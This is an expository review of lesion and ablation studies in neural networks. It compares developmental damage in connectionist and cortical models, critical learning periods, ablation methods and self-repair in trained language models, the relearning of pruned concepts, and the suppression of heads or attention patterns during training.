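The second simulation tested Residual Normality directly. Its network had two routes from input to output, one direct and the other through 20 extra units, which made it slower to learn but better at exceptions. With normal training, regular verbs came to rely more on the direct route and exceptions more on the indirect one. When either route was damaged before training, the other took over some of its function, but performance was somewhat worse on every type of verb. The damaged networks were also more vulnerable to a second injury after training, even if they had been performing reasonably well.

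Residual Normality did hold in another version, where Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith trained the direct route only on regular verbs and the indirect route only on exceptions. (Gradient routing uses the same principle.) After early damage to the indirect route, both versions did badly on exceptions and well on regular verbs, so test scores alone would not show whether the direct route had developed normally, as it did in this version, or had compensated for the damage, as it did in the other.

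### Two replies

In a commentary published with the article, Christine Temple and Harald Clahsen objected that no known developmental disorder had produced a fundamentally different mental organisation. They pointed to children with one severe difficulty and excellent related skills, such as those who cannot carry out arithmetic procedures but recall number facts with 95% accuracy. They also argued that the second simulation supported Residual Normality, because regular verbs seemed to survive damage to the indirect route.

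Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith replied that accuracy on regular verbs had fallen slightly, from 100% to 99% when the indirect route lost 60% of its connections and to 95% when it lost 90%. They are right about their simulation, and a standard test given to a child could easily miss a drop that small. But the simulation cannot show that children's brains compensate in the same way, and Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith describe it as an abstract model that only widens the range of possible explanations.

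In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan agreed with the warning and wanted to extend it to adults. They reran the first simulation with two kinds of early damage. In one, they removed 80% of the connections. In the other, they left the network intact but often removed the regular ending from the training examples, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it.

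| Condition | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intact network | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missing 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

Neuropsychologists would usually take opposite deficits like these as evidence of two separate mechanisms, but this network has only one. The second kind of damage removed a signal rather than a component, though someone who saw only the finished network's scores could mistake it for the loss of a component.

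### Establishing and maintaining a function

The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that a brain may need more tissue to establish an ability than to keep it. If so, an early injury could prevent an ability from developing even though the same injury in adulthood would leave it intact.

Varier, Kaiser and Forsyth (2011), in *Establishing, versus maintaining, brain function*, tested this idea in a model of the cortex controlling a simple arm. The motor cortex was a grid of 400 neurons. Connections strengthened when the neurons at both ends were active together, and over about 800 cycles the neurons driving each muscle gathered into clusters. Varier and colleagues removed between 1% and 16% of the motor neurons at five points, from 10% to 80% of the way through this process. They then let the model run to 1,000 cycles and compared its muscle activity with that of an intact copy.

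Earlier lesions had larger effects, even though they left more time for recovery. Lesions scattered across the cortex did more harm than single patches of the same size, especially early on. Some early lesions seemed harmless for hundreds of cycles before muscle activity became unstable. This delay resembles the late deficits in Goldman-Rakic's monkeys.

In the young model, every neuron is only weakly active and needs input from its neighbours to become strongly active. An early lesion therefore disrupts the healthy neurons around it, and a scattered lesion disrupts more of them because it has more neighbours. In the mature model, neurons depend much less on each other, and strongly connected neighbours drive the same targets, so if one is lost, another can still drive those targets.

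This seems to contradict Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, whose networks were impaired far less by early loss of connections than by late loss. But their late-damaged networks had no chance to recover, while Varier and colleagues let all of theirs continue learning. The learning rules also differ. The verb networks receive the correct answer and adjust until they match it, but the model cortex has no target to correct it after a lesion. Its score measures difference from an intact copy, so an unusual but usable arrangement could count as damage.

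Varier and colleagues modelled only local reorganisation. Their network cannot grow or keep the long-distance connections that probably explain much of the recovery after injuries around birth, so the researchers apply their results to somewhat older children.

In Keskin (2026), *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, the middle of training seemed to be the worst time to remove cells. The network has 2,000 neurons that communicate in brief pulses, plus 40 extra cells that link the input directly to the output. It learns to tell fast firing patterns from slow ones, and despite the title, Keskin does not claim to model social behaviour. Keskin disabled the extra cells at different points in a 50-epoch training run.

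| Epoch of removal | Runs that failed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 of 13 |
| 5 | 2 of 13 |
| 10 | 1 of 12 |
| 25 | 1 of 12 |
| 50 (end of training) | 0 of 12 |

Keskin argues that the other neurons come to depend on the extra cells during training and cannot always adjust to losing them. The counts are far too small to establish this, since chance could easily produce the difference between no failures and two failures in 13 runs. The failures at epochs 10 and 25 also came from the same starting weights.

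The lack of failures at epoch 0 is also hard to reconcile with Keskin's main experiment, in which 15 of 50 networks that never had the extra cells failed to learn, compared with 1 of 50 that had them. If the true failure rate were 30%, 13 networks in a row would succeed only about 1% of the time. In a separate test, disabling the cells after training made no difference to 16 of 20 networks, though accuracy in one fell from 99% to 62%. The extra cells may help with learning and usually be unnecessary afterwards, like the motor cortex pathway in Wolff and colleagues' rats, but there is only weak evidence that losing them is especially harmful midway through training.

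### Critical learning periods

The best-known evidence for critical periods in artificial networks comes from removing a signal while leaving every component in place. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They then trained the network on sharp images for another 160 epochs, as many as the comparison network had in total.

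If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the trained network made clearly more errors, up to three times as many. In a second experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The harm was greatest when the blur started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it started late. The curve of harm against starting time resembled one from kittens that had one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

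Networks recovered fully after training on upside-down images or with shuffled category labels. Replacing the images with random noise did some harm, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. From blurred images, the network learns, falsely, that pictures have no fine detail, and it builds on that. Similarly, keeping kittens in the dark can prolong their critical period and do less harm than letting them see abnormally.

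Achille and colleagues explain the critical period using Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. If δw is a small change to the weights w, the average change in the predictions is, up to a constant factor,

δwᵀ F δw

where F is the Fisher information matrix. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they added up its diagonal entries:

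tr(F) = average of ‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here x is an image from the data, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and p(y|x) is the probability the network gives that label. A large total means that the predictions depend strongly on the exact values of the weights. Changing or even removing a weight with little Fisher information has little effect on the predictions.

The total Fisher information rose steeply early in training and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Normally the middle layers held most of the information, but after training on blurred images the upper layers held more. The network shifted information back to the middle layers if the blur ended early, but the distribution hardly changed if it ended late. Achille and colleagues call this a loss of "information plasticity". Their evidence is a correlation,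 however, since they did not change the Fisher information independently to see whether the critical period moved.

### Competition between pathways

Researchers later looked for the cause in simpler networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) found critical periods for combining two sources of information, even in deep linear networks, which only multiply and add, but not in shallow networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), by the same researchers, studied a linear network with two parallel pathways, one of which was temporarily stopped from learning. Stopping it early led the other pathway to learn everything, while stopping it late had no effect. The effect of stopping it early grew with the number of layers.

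The two-unit network from the first section shows why depth matters. Suppose each unit now has two weights in a row, so its contribution is their product, and all four weights start at 0.1. Each unit contributes 0.01 at first, and normal training ends with both contributing 0.5. Now suppose unit 2 cannot learn until unit 1's weights reach 0.2, which raises unit 1's contribution to 0.04. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight in the same unit, so unit 1 learns faster from then on. Its weights stay twice as large as unit 2's, and training ends with contributions of 0.8 and 0.2.

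If each unit had only one weight, the same starting contributions of 0.04 and 0.01 would have grown to almost equal values, 0.515 and 0.485. If unit 2 stops learning after training has finished, its contribution doesn't change in either network, because there is no error left to learn from.

The output is correct in all of these cases, so testing the whole network would not reveal any damage. Ablating unit 1 would reveal it, because unit 2 alone now gives 0.2 when it should give 0.5. Closing one of a kitten's eyes causes similar hidden damage.

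Kleinman and colleagues also reproduced a more specific finding from animals. When they permanently prevented the favoured pathway from learning one feature, the deprived pathway learned only that feature. This is good evidence that competition, not just lack of use, had held the deprived pathway back. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this effect from a general loss of the ability to learn, because it comes from an artificial defect in one half of the network and the other half compensates for it.

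### Resetting the learning rate

Achille and colleagues reported that no amount of further training repaired the damage from blurred images. But their usual schedule reduced the learning rate by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blurred images the rate had fallen to about 5% of its starting value. When training on sharp images began, each update could therefore make only small changes to the network's weights.

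Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and found the same decline. Resetting the learning rate to its original value when switching to sharp images almost eliminated the decline. Higher rates led to better recovery, while restarting at a very low rate could make the decline worse. Pawlak also found that training on just 1,000 clean images before the full set did more harm than blurring, but resetting the learning rate removed this harm completely.

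Achille and colleagues also found a critical period, over a longer timescale, when they kept the learning rate constant, so a falling rate cannot be the whole explanation. However, that constant rate was only 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. Pawlak's result suggests that the trained network can still learn what it missed if it takes large enough steps. In the two-pathway example, by contrast, a higher rate would not help unit 2, because no error is left and so the slope is zero.

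Pawlak also blurred the images of only some categories. The network then confused these categories with each other and with the clean ones, though its overall accuracy could remain high. Withholding part of the training signal can therefore leave a narrow deficit that is hard to notice from average accuracy. Pawlak reports that resetting the learning rate was less effective against these errors.

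### How far brains and networks are comparable

Critical periods in animals are usually attributed to biochemical changes that make the brain less able to rewire as it matures. Ordinary artificial networks do not go through such changes, so their critical periods must have another cause. A critical period can therefore occur without maturation, though maturation may still matter in animals. Achille and colleagues say that the resemblance does not make their networks a valid model of the brain.

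Thomas and Johnson describe two ways a critical period can end without a biological clock. In one, learning itself ends the period. In a model of how chicks become attached to an object they see early in life, a network that had seen one object 100 times switched its preference after 150 views of another. A network that had seen the first object 125 times did not switch even after 900 views of the second, because the first already took up most of the available units.

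In the other example, the network could still learn, but its training input no longer caused it to. A model trained on the single Japanese sound that lies between English "r" and "l" kept treating both English sounds as that one. Exaggerated versions of "r" and "l" were different enough to activate new units, so the model quickly learned to tell them apart. It could then distinguish the normal versions too. Japanese adults can learn the distinction in the same way. An apparent loss of the ability to learn may therefore be a problem with the training material.

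Young brains can rewire themselves after an injury, but in most artificial networks, training changes only the strength of existing connections. Simulations without rewiring therefore probably underestimate how well a very young brain can recover.

Researchers can freeze every weight in a network or restore its original learning rate, which they cannot do with an animal. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising the learning rate again can bring back much of the learning typical of early training. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that networks' ability to adapt declines most very early in training, and that periodic resets can eventually lead to a stage where it declines almost not at all.

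The end of a critical period does less to prevent later learning in an artificial network than the biological comparison suggests. The weights can still be trained, and anyone who controls the training can choose a higher learning rate or better examples. A network that missed a signal early may still learn it well under a different training schedule, even if it would learn it poorly under the original one.

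## Ablating components of trained models

Most of the simulated networks in the previous section kept learning after the damage. Researchers studying how a language model works usually use post hoc ablation, which allows no further learning.

### Running and scoring an ablation

A popular test is the indirect object task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers usually measure performance on the task by the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name.

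To run an ablation, a researcher feeds the model a set of prompts and records the margins, then repeats the run with the component's output replaced by some other value. The average fall in the margin is the component's total effect.

A researcher can also estimate a component's contribution without ablating it. The residual stream is a sum, and the model's last step converts it into logits, so one can calculate how much of the margin comes directly from one component's output. This direct effect leaves out what later components do with that output.

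The measured effect of ablating a component depends heavily on the value that replaces its output. Suppose a component outputs 9 for half of all inputs and 11 for the other half, and the rest of the network subtracts 10, so the final answer is −1 or 1. The damage in this table is the average squared difference between the ablated network's answer and the intact network's.

| Method | Replacement for the component's output | Damage |
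| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | Zero | 101 |
| Mean ablation | Its average output, 10 | 1 |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another input, chosen at random | 2 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage, here also 10 | 1 |

All four methods remove the information about which kind of input the network received. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10 that the rest of the network relies on, so a researcher who used zero ablation might call the component essential, while one who used mean ablation might call it minor.

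Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, which may convey something false (the wrong name, for instance) or put later components in a state that never occurred in training. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. It uses the value

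a* = the a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction for input x, M(x, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. In the example above, the best constant is simply the mean. Real networks are not linear, and the average of a component's outputs may be a value it never produces, so Li and Janson search for the best constant by gradient descent.

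The methods were compared on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Because all of these methods delete the same information, the extra damage from the other three must come from spoofing.

The ranking of components also changed with the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement value from a matching prompt with different names. Counterfactual ablation causes less confusion but requires designing suitable pairs of prompts for every task. Its component rankings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those from optimal ablation and 0.59 with those from zero ablation.

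A drawback of optimal ablation is that fitting the constant is a small amount of learning after the removal, even though the weights stay fixed. Zero ablation shows more directly what would happen in practice if someone simply deleted a part.

### Less damage than expected

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using outputs from 15 other prompts as replacements. They tested the model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a certain athlete plays. For most layers and prompts, the logit of the model's preferred answer fell by less than the layer's direct effect. It should have fallen by at least that much, because ablating a layer also disrupts later components that use its output.

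In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less when an attention layer that supported that answer was ablated.

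*The Hydra Effect* found that these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The size of the lost contribution best predicted the response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variation. Nearly all of the response at that layer came from the MLP layers. Self-repair can develop without dropout, since Chinchilla was trained without it. Other researchers had suspected that dropout causes self-repair by training networks to cope with missing units.

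Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads and used ordinary text. They measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously. When the same head was ablated, later components might make up for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, where the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that a single mechanism could explain this.

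### Spare parts

One possible mechanism is redundancy. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the output in the indirect object task. Ablating all three lowers the correct name's margin over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their combined direct effect from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

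Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the backups do the repairing. They ablated the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

They also used the double ablation to find backups, like the second lesions in Kennard and Goldman's monkeys. They ablated each of the other heads twice, once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew in the second case. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead ablated other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

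Ablating only one of the two groups understates its importance, as with the two eye-movement areas in monkeys.

### Rescaling and opposition

Some self-repair needs no spare part. Just before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number, S, that is proportional to the stream's overall size. This is layer normalization. Removing a head that was pushing in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. If no other component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that

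change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% rescaling makes up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero-ablating one last-layer head sometimes raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head had been supporting that token. No other component came after this head, so only rescaling could have caused the increase.

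A third mechanism is opposition, as in the earlier example of a head that adds 5 and a neuron that subtracts it. If a later component normally cancels 70% of what a head contributes, ablating the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30% of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda found that a few MLP neurons often account for much of this cancellation. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Different prompts involved different neurons, which may be part of why self-repair looks noisy.

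Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the three mechanisms together on the indirect object task:

fall in the margin = lost direct effect − released suppression − backup response − rescaling

Suppression here comes from attention heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name led to 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the backup response for 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for rescaling.

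Gupta and colleagues then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. When an ablation removed 0.5 logits of direct effect, the 410-million-parameter model compensated for slightly more than all of it, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. The small model had much more suppression to release, equal to about 25% of its normal margin, compared with 5% in the large one.

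The largest model had useful backups, since it lost another 0.30 logits when they were held at their normal outputs. But changes in other heads may have cancelled much of their benefit. Size cannot be the only factor, because the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia recovered only about a third of a similar loss, while the similarly sized Chinchilla model recovered 70%. Those two experiments used different tasks, though, and McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of the Chinchilla model.

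### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components constantly push against others, and that an ablation reveals this by removing what they push against. On their account, nothing in the model needs to change its behaviour when a part fails, although the word "repair" suggests that something does.

An ordinary ablation compares only two conditions, with the component and without it. A component that switches on in an emergency could give the same two results as one that always responds in proportion to its input, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal in small steps.

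They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted, and asked models whether each was true. For a neuron that responds differently to the two versions, they defined the dose of an intervention as

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the value the experimenter gives the neuron, m is the midpoint between its normal values for the two statements, and Δ is its value for the other statement minus its value for the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

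Suppose a neuron's value is 6 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which moves it well past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, setting it to zero is a dose of 2, which doubles the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be further from 0 for individual pairs.

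Ahmad and colleagues identified a "core" of one or two neurons in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Replacing the core's values with those from the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's total preference for the correct verdict. The researchers then set the core to various doses and measured how much other neurons and single directions contributed to the verdict at each dose. They chose these parts because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

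A part that switches on only when the core fails should contribute the same amount at first and then suddenly more. A part that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the part's contribution to the correct verdict, "own" is what it contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the part contributes more when the core's signal is weaker, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the part is a relay that passes the core's signal on.

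Of the 81 parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of a part's range. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

One Gemma neuron went from lowering the margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed. A neuron that always pushes against the core's signal can produce this apparent rescue, because it favors the correct answer once the core favors the wrong one.

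The connection is also visible in the weights before any intervention. Parts whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match predicts how steep a part's slope is but not its direction, and it predicts the part's effect in the intact model about equally well.

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. Seven of the ten heads they could test responded linearly, and all seven had a counterbalancing effect. They conclude that the backup heads were already active before any other head failed.

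The evidence against a sudden switch is good, but it comes mainly from one task in which the model answers with a single word. The parts were chosen for their readable connection to truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. Five doses are too few to rule out a gentle curve, and the response levels off beyond −1. Thirteen of the 81 parts and three of the ten heads did not fit.

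Redundancy can also remain when the slope is negative. The backup heads that Gong and colleagues studied were already adding 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and they added 1.68 after the ablation. The name movers may well have been suppressing them before the ablation, as Ahmad and colleagues propose, but the backup heads still produce the correct name themselves. If a component only subtracts less after an ablation, the answer still depends on other components that support it. Anyone trying to remove an ability has to find the components that produce the answer themselves, because they provide another route to it.

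Constant opposition seems common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous one had added, with an average similarity of about −0.2 on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical in direction). When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. But GPT-2 did not show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern cannot explain that model's backup heads.

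### Damage to other abilities

Researchers may also learn little about the ability they are studying from a large drop in performance. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined circuits, which are small sets of components that researchers believe carry out a particular task. They used five models and six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units that seemed most important. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the examples.

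| | Circuits of heads and MLP layers | Circuits of MLP neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical share of one example's important units that belong to the task's circuit | 89% | 4% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Ablating an addition circuit made of attention heads and layers may therefore harm addition largely because it harms the model's performance in general. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but on any single example, nearly all the important neurons were outside the circuit.

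A second method of choosing important units gave the same contrast, with gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points, but it often chose different components. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' circuits of heads and layers for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. An ablation study therefore needs to test unrelated tasks as well, and a circuit found by one method may not be the only one or the right one.

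### Training after the ablation

If training resumes after an ablation, the weights of the remaining components can also change. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, using three small models fine-tuned to label the names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and trained the models on the same task again. The scores below are F1 scores, which account for both missed names and false alarms; 1 is perfect.

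| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

After retraining, the removed concept reappeared in other neurons. In DistilBERT, the neurons most sensitive to place names had been concentrated in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of the neurons that came to represent the concept had already responded to related words. For example, one that had responded strongly to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also began to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

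Lo and colleagues gave an early demonstration that deleting the neurons for a concept does not keep it out of a model after retraining. Their results are weaker evidence that the models retained hidden knowledge of place names, because the retraining data contained labelled place names and the models could have learned them again. DistilBERT needed two epochs to recover most of its performance, not many fewer than the three epochs of its original fine-tuning, and the study did not include a comparable network that had never learned the task. In DistilGPT2, pruning random neurons did more damage than pruning the chosen ones, which suggests that the ranking used to choose them had not found the neurons that mattered most.

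*Rethinking Benign Relearning* offers better evidence of leftover knowledge, because its retraining data did not contain the forgotten content.

### Use and development

Ablating a component of a trained network can show that the network uses it on the inputs tested, given a particular replacement value. Whether a head counts as a "backup head" also depends on the inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names even when the usual name movers are intact.

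Ablating a component after training cannot show whether the network needed it to learn, so some researchers look for clues in copies of a model saved earlier in training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition between neighbouring layers in one model 5% of the way through its training. The opposition had begun to appear by 21% and grew stronger after that.

Gupta and colleagues used saved copies to investigate why suppression heads develop. In the smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favour the correct name more strongly than the final output does, and the suppression heads may develop to correct this excess. The excess and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, which fits this explanation, but both could also have had a common cause. Testing the explanation would require preventing the excess during training.

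## Suppressing components and signals during training

Researchers have suppressed attention heads, attention patterns, parts of the training signal and directions in the residual stream during training. Several also ablated the same thing after training, and the two results often differ.

### How induction heads work

Much of this work concerns induction heads, which copy from earlier in a text. If B followed A before, these heads make B more likely after the next A.

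This kind of copying takes two attention heads in different layers, because B's position initially contains no information about the token before it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so B's position then contains a record of A. When A appears again, the induction head uses this record to attend to B's position and copies B to the output.

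Induction heads usually form within a short stretch of training, while the loss falls steeply. At about the same time, models get better at in-context learning, or picking up a task from examples in the prompt. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce a wide range of in-context learning abilities.

### Training with one head

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on a task that requires copying. Each input shows two written characters with their labels, then one of the characters again, and the network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random from one input to the next, so memorising them does not help. The network first learned to pick one of the two labels at random, which gives 50% accuracy. Much later, accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as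 induction heads formed among the eight heads of the second layer.

Singh and colleagues then ablated these heads one at a time in the finished network. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. But when they kept a single head and ablated the other seven, the strongest reached 98% accuracy by itself, and several others also did well. The heads were redundant, even though the network had been trained without dropout, so the single ablations alone could have made most of them look irrelevant to the task.

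Next, they repeated the training from the same starting weights with seven of the eight heads switched off throughout. The network learned the task almost perfectly whichever head remained, but the abrupt improvement came later, so the extra heads had sped up learning without being necessary for it.

Both experiments show that the network can do without any particular head, but for different reasons. After a late ablation, the other heads have already learned the task. In the retrained network, the one remaining head has to learn it from scratch, and only this experiment reveals the delay. How well a head performed by itself was also a poor guide to its role in the full network. The head that became second strongest in the full network was the third slowest to learn by itself.

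### Supplying a part instead of removing it

Switching a head off is one use of clamping, a technique in which the experimenter fixes some of the network's internal activity at chosen values throughout training. The experimenter can also choose the values that a perfectly working part would produce. Singh and colleagues used this to find out why induction heads form so suddenly.

They suspected that several parts had to develop together. Suppose a network's output is the product of three numbers, a × b × c, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The slope for a is

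−(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this slope is only about −0.01. The slopes for b and c are equally small, so each number barely changes until the other two have grown. The loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops. If the experimenter clamps b and c at 1, the slope for a is −0.9, and a grows quickly from the first step.

In the real network, giving the first layer perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the sudden drop in loss. Supplying the first layer's whole contribution shortened the drop from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When Singh and colleagues supplied everything except the final copying of the label, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: recording the previous token, matching it to the current one, and copying the result. Increasing the number of possible labels delayed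 the whole process by making copying harder to learn, although earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy. Increasing the number of characters made matching harder.

Post hoc ablation could have shown that the finished network uses all three parts, but not which of them had held up learning.

Other parts of a network might also help induction heads to form and then become unnecessary. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simplified two-layer transformer. They proved that training it from zero weights can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Three of these make up the induction head, one for each of the steps above. When they held the other 16 at zero throughout training, the induction head formed as before, or slightly sooner, so it needed no temporary support in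 this network. However, the proof assumes idealised random data, and a language model learns many other things at the same time.

### Penalising attention to related words

Chen and colleagues suppressed a pattern of attention that could appear in any head of BERT, a language model that learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. During training, some of BERT's heads come to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Other researchers had found that pruning these heads from a trained model did more damage than pruning other heads. This suggested that the heads were important, but the model might only have adapted to their presence. Across training runs, models with more of this grammatical attention were not better at grammar.

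To suppress the pattern, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is the usual loss for predicting hidden words. The inner sum covers the words xⱼ that depend grammatically on the word xᵢ, and γ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives results after 100,000 training steps, averaged over three runs. GLUE is a set of general language tasks. BLiMP measures how often the model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, so random guessing would score 0.5.

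| Penalty | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Throughout training | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| First 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reversed throughout, to encourage the pattern | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

In normal training, the specialised attention appeared abruptly, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither jump occurred. Chen and colleagues conclude that this attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. The scores support a somewhat weaker claim, since the penalised model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing. The researchers also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty may do more than prevent heads from specialising, because it also discourages useful information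 from passing between related words.

Suppressing the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty stayed on, the model improved in a different way at around 6,000 steps, through what Chen and colleagues call an alternative strategy that competes with the grammatical one. If the penalty was lifted before this change, the specialised attention still appeared, sometimes earlier and more strongly than usual. If it was lifted well afterwards, the abrupt rise never came. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models.

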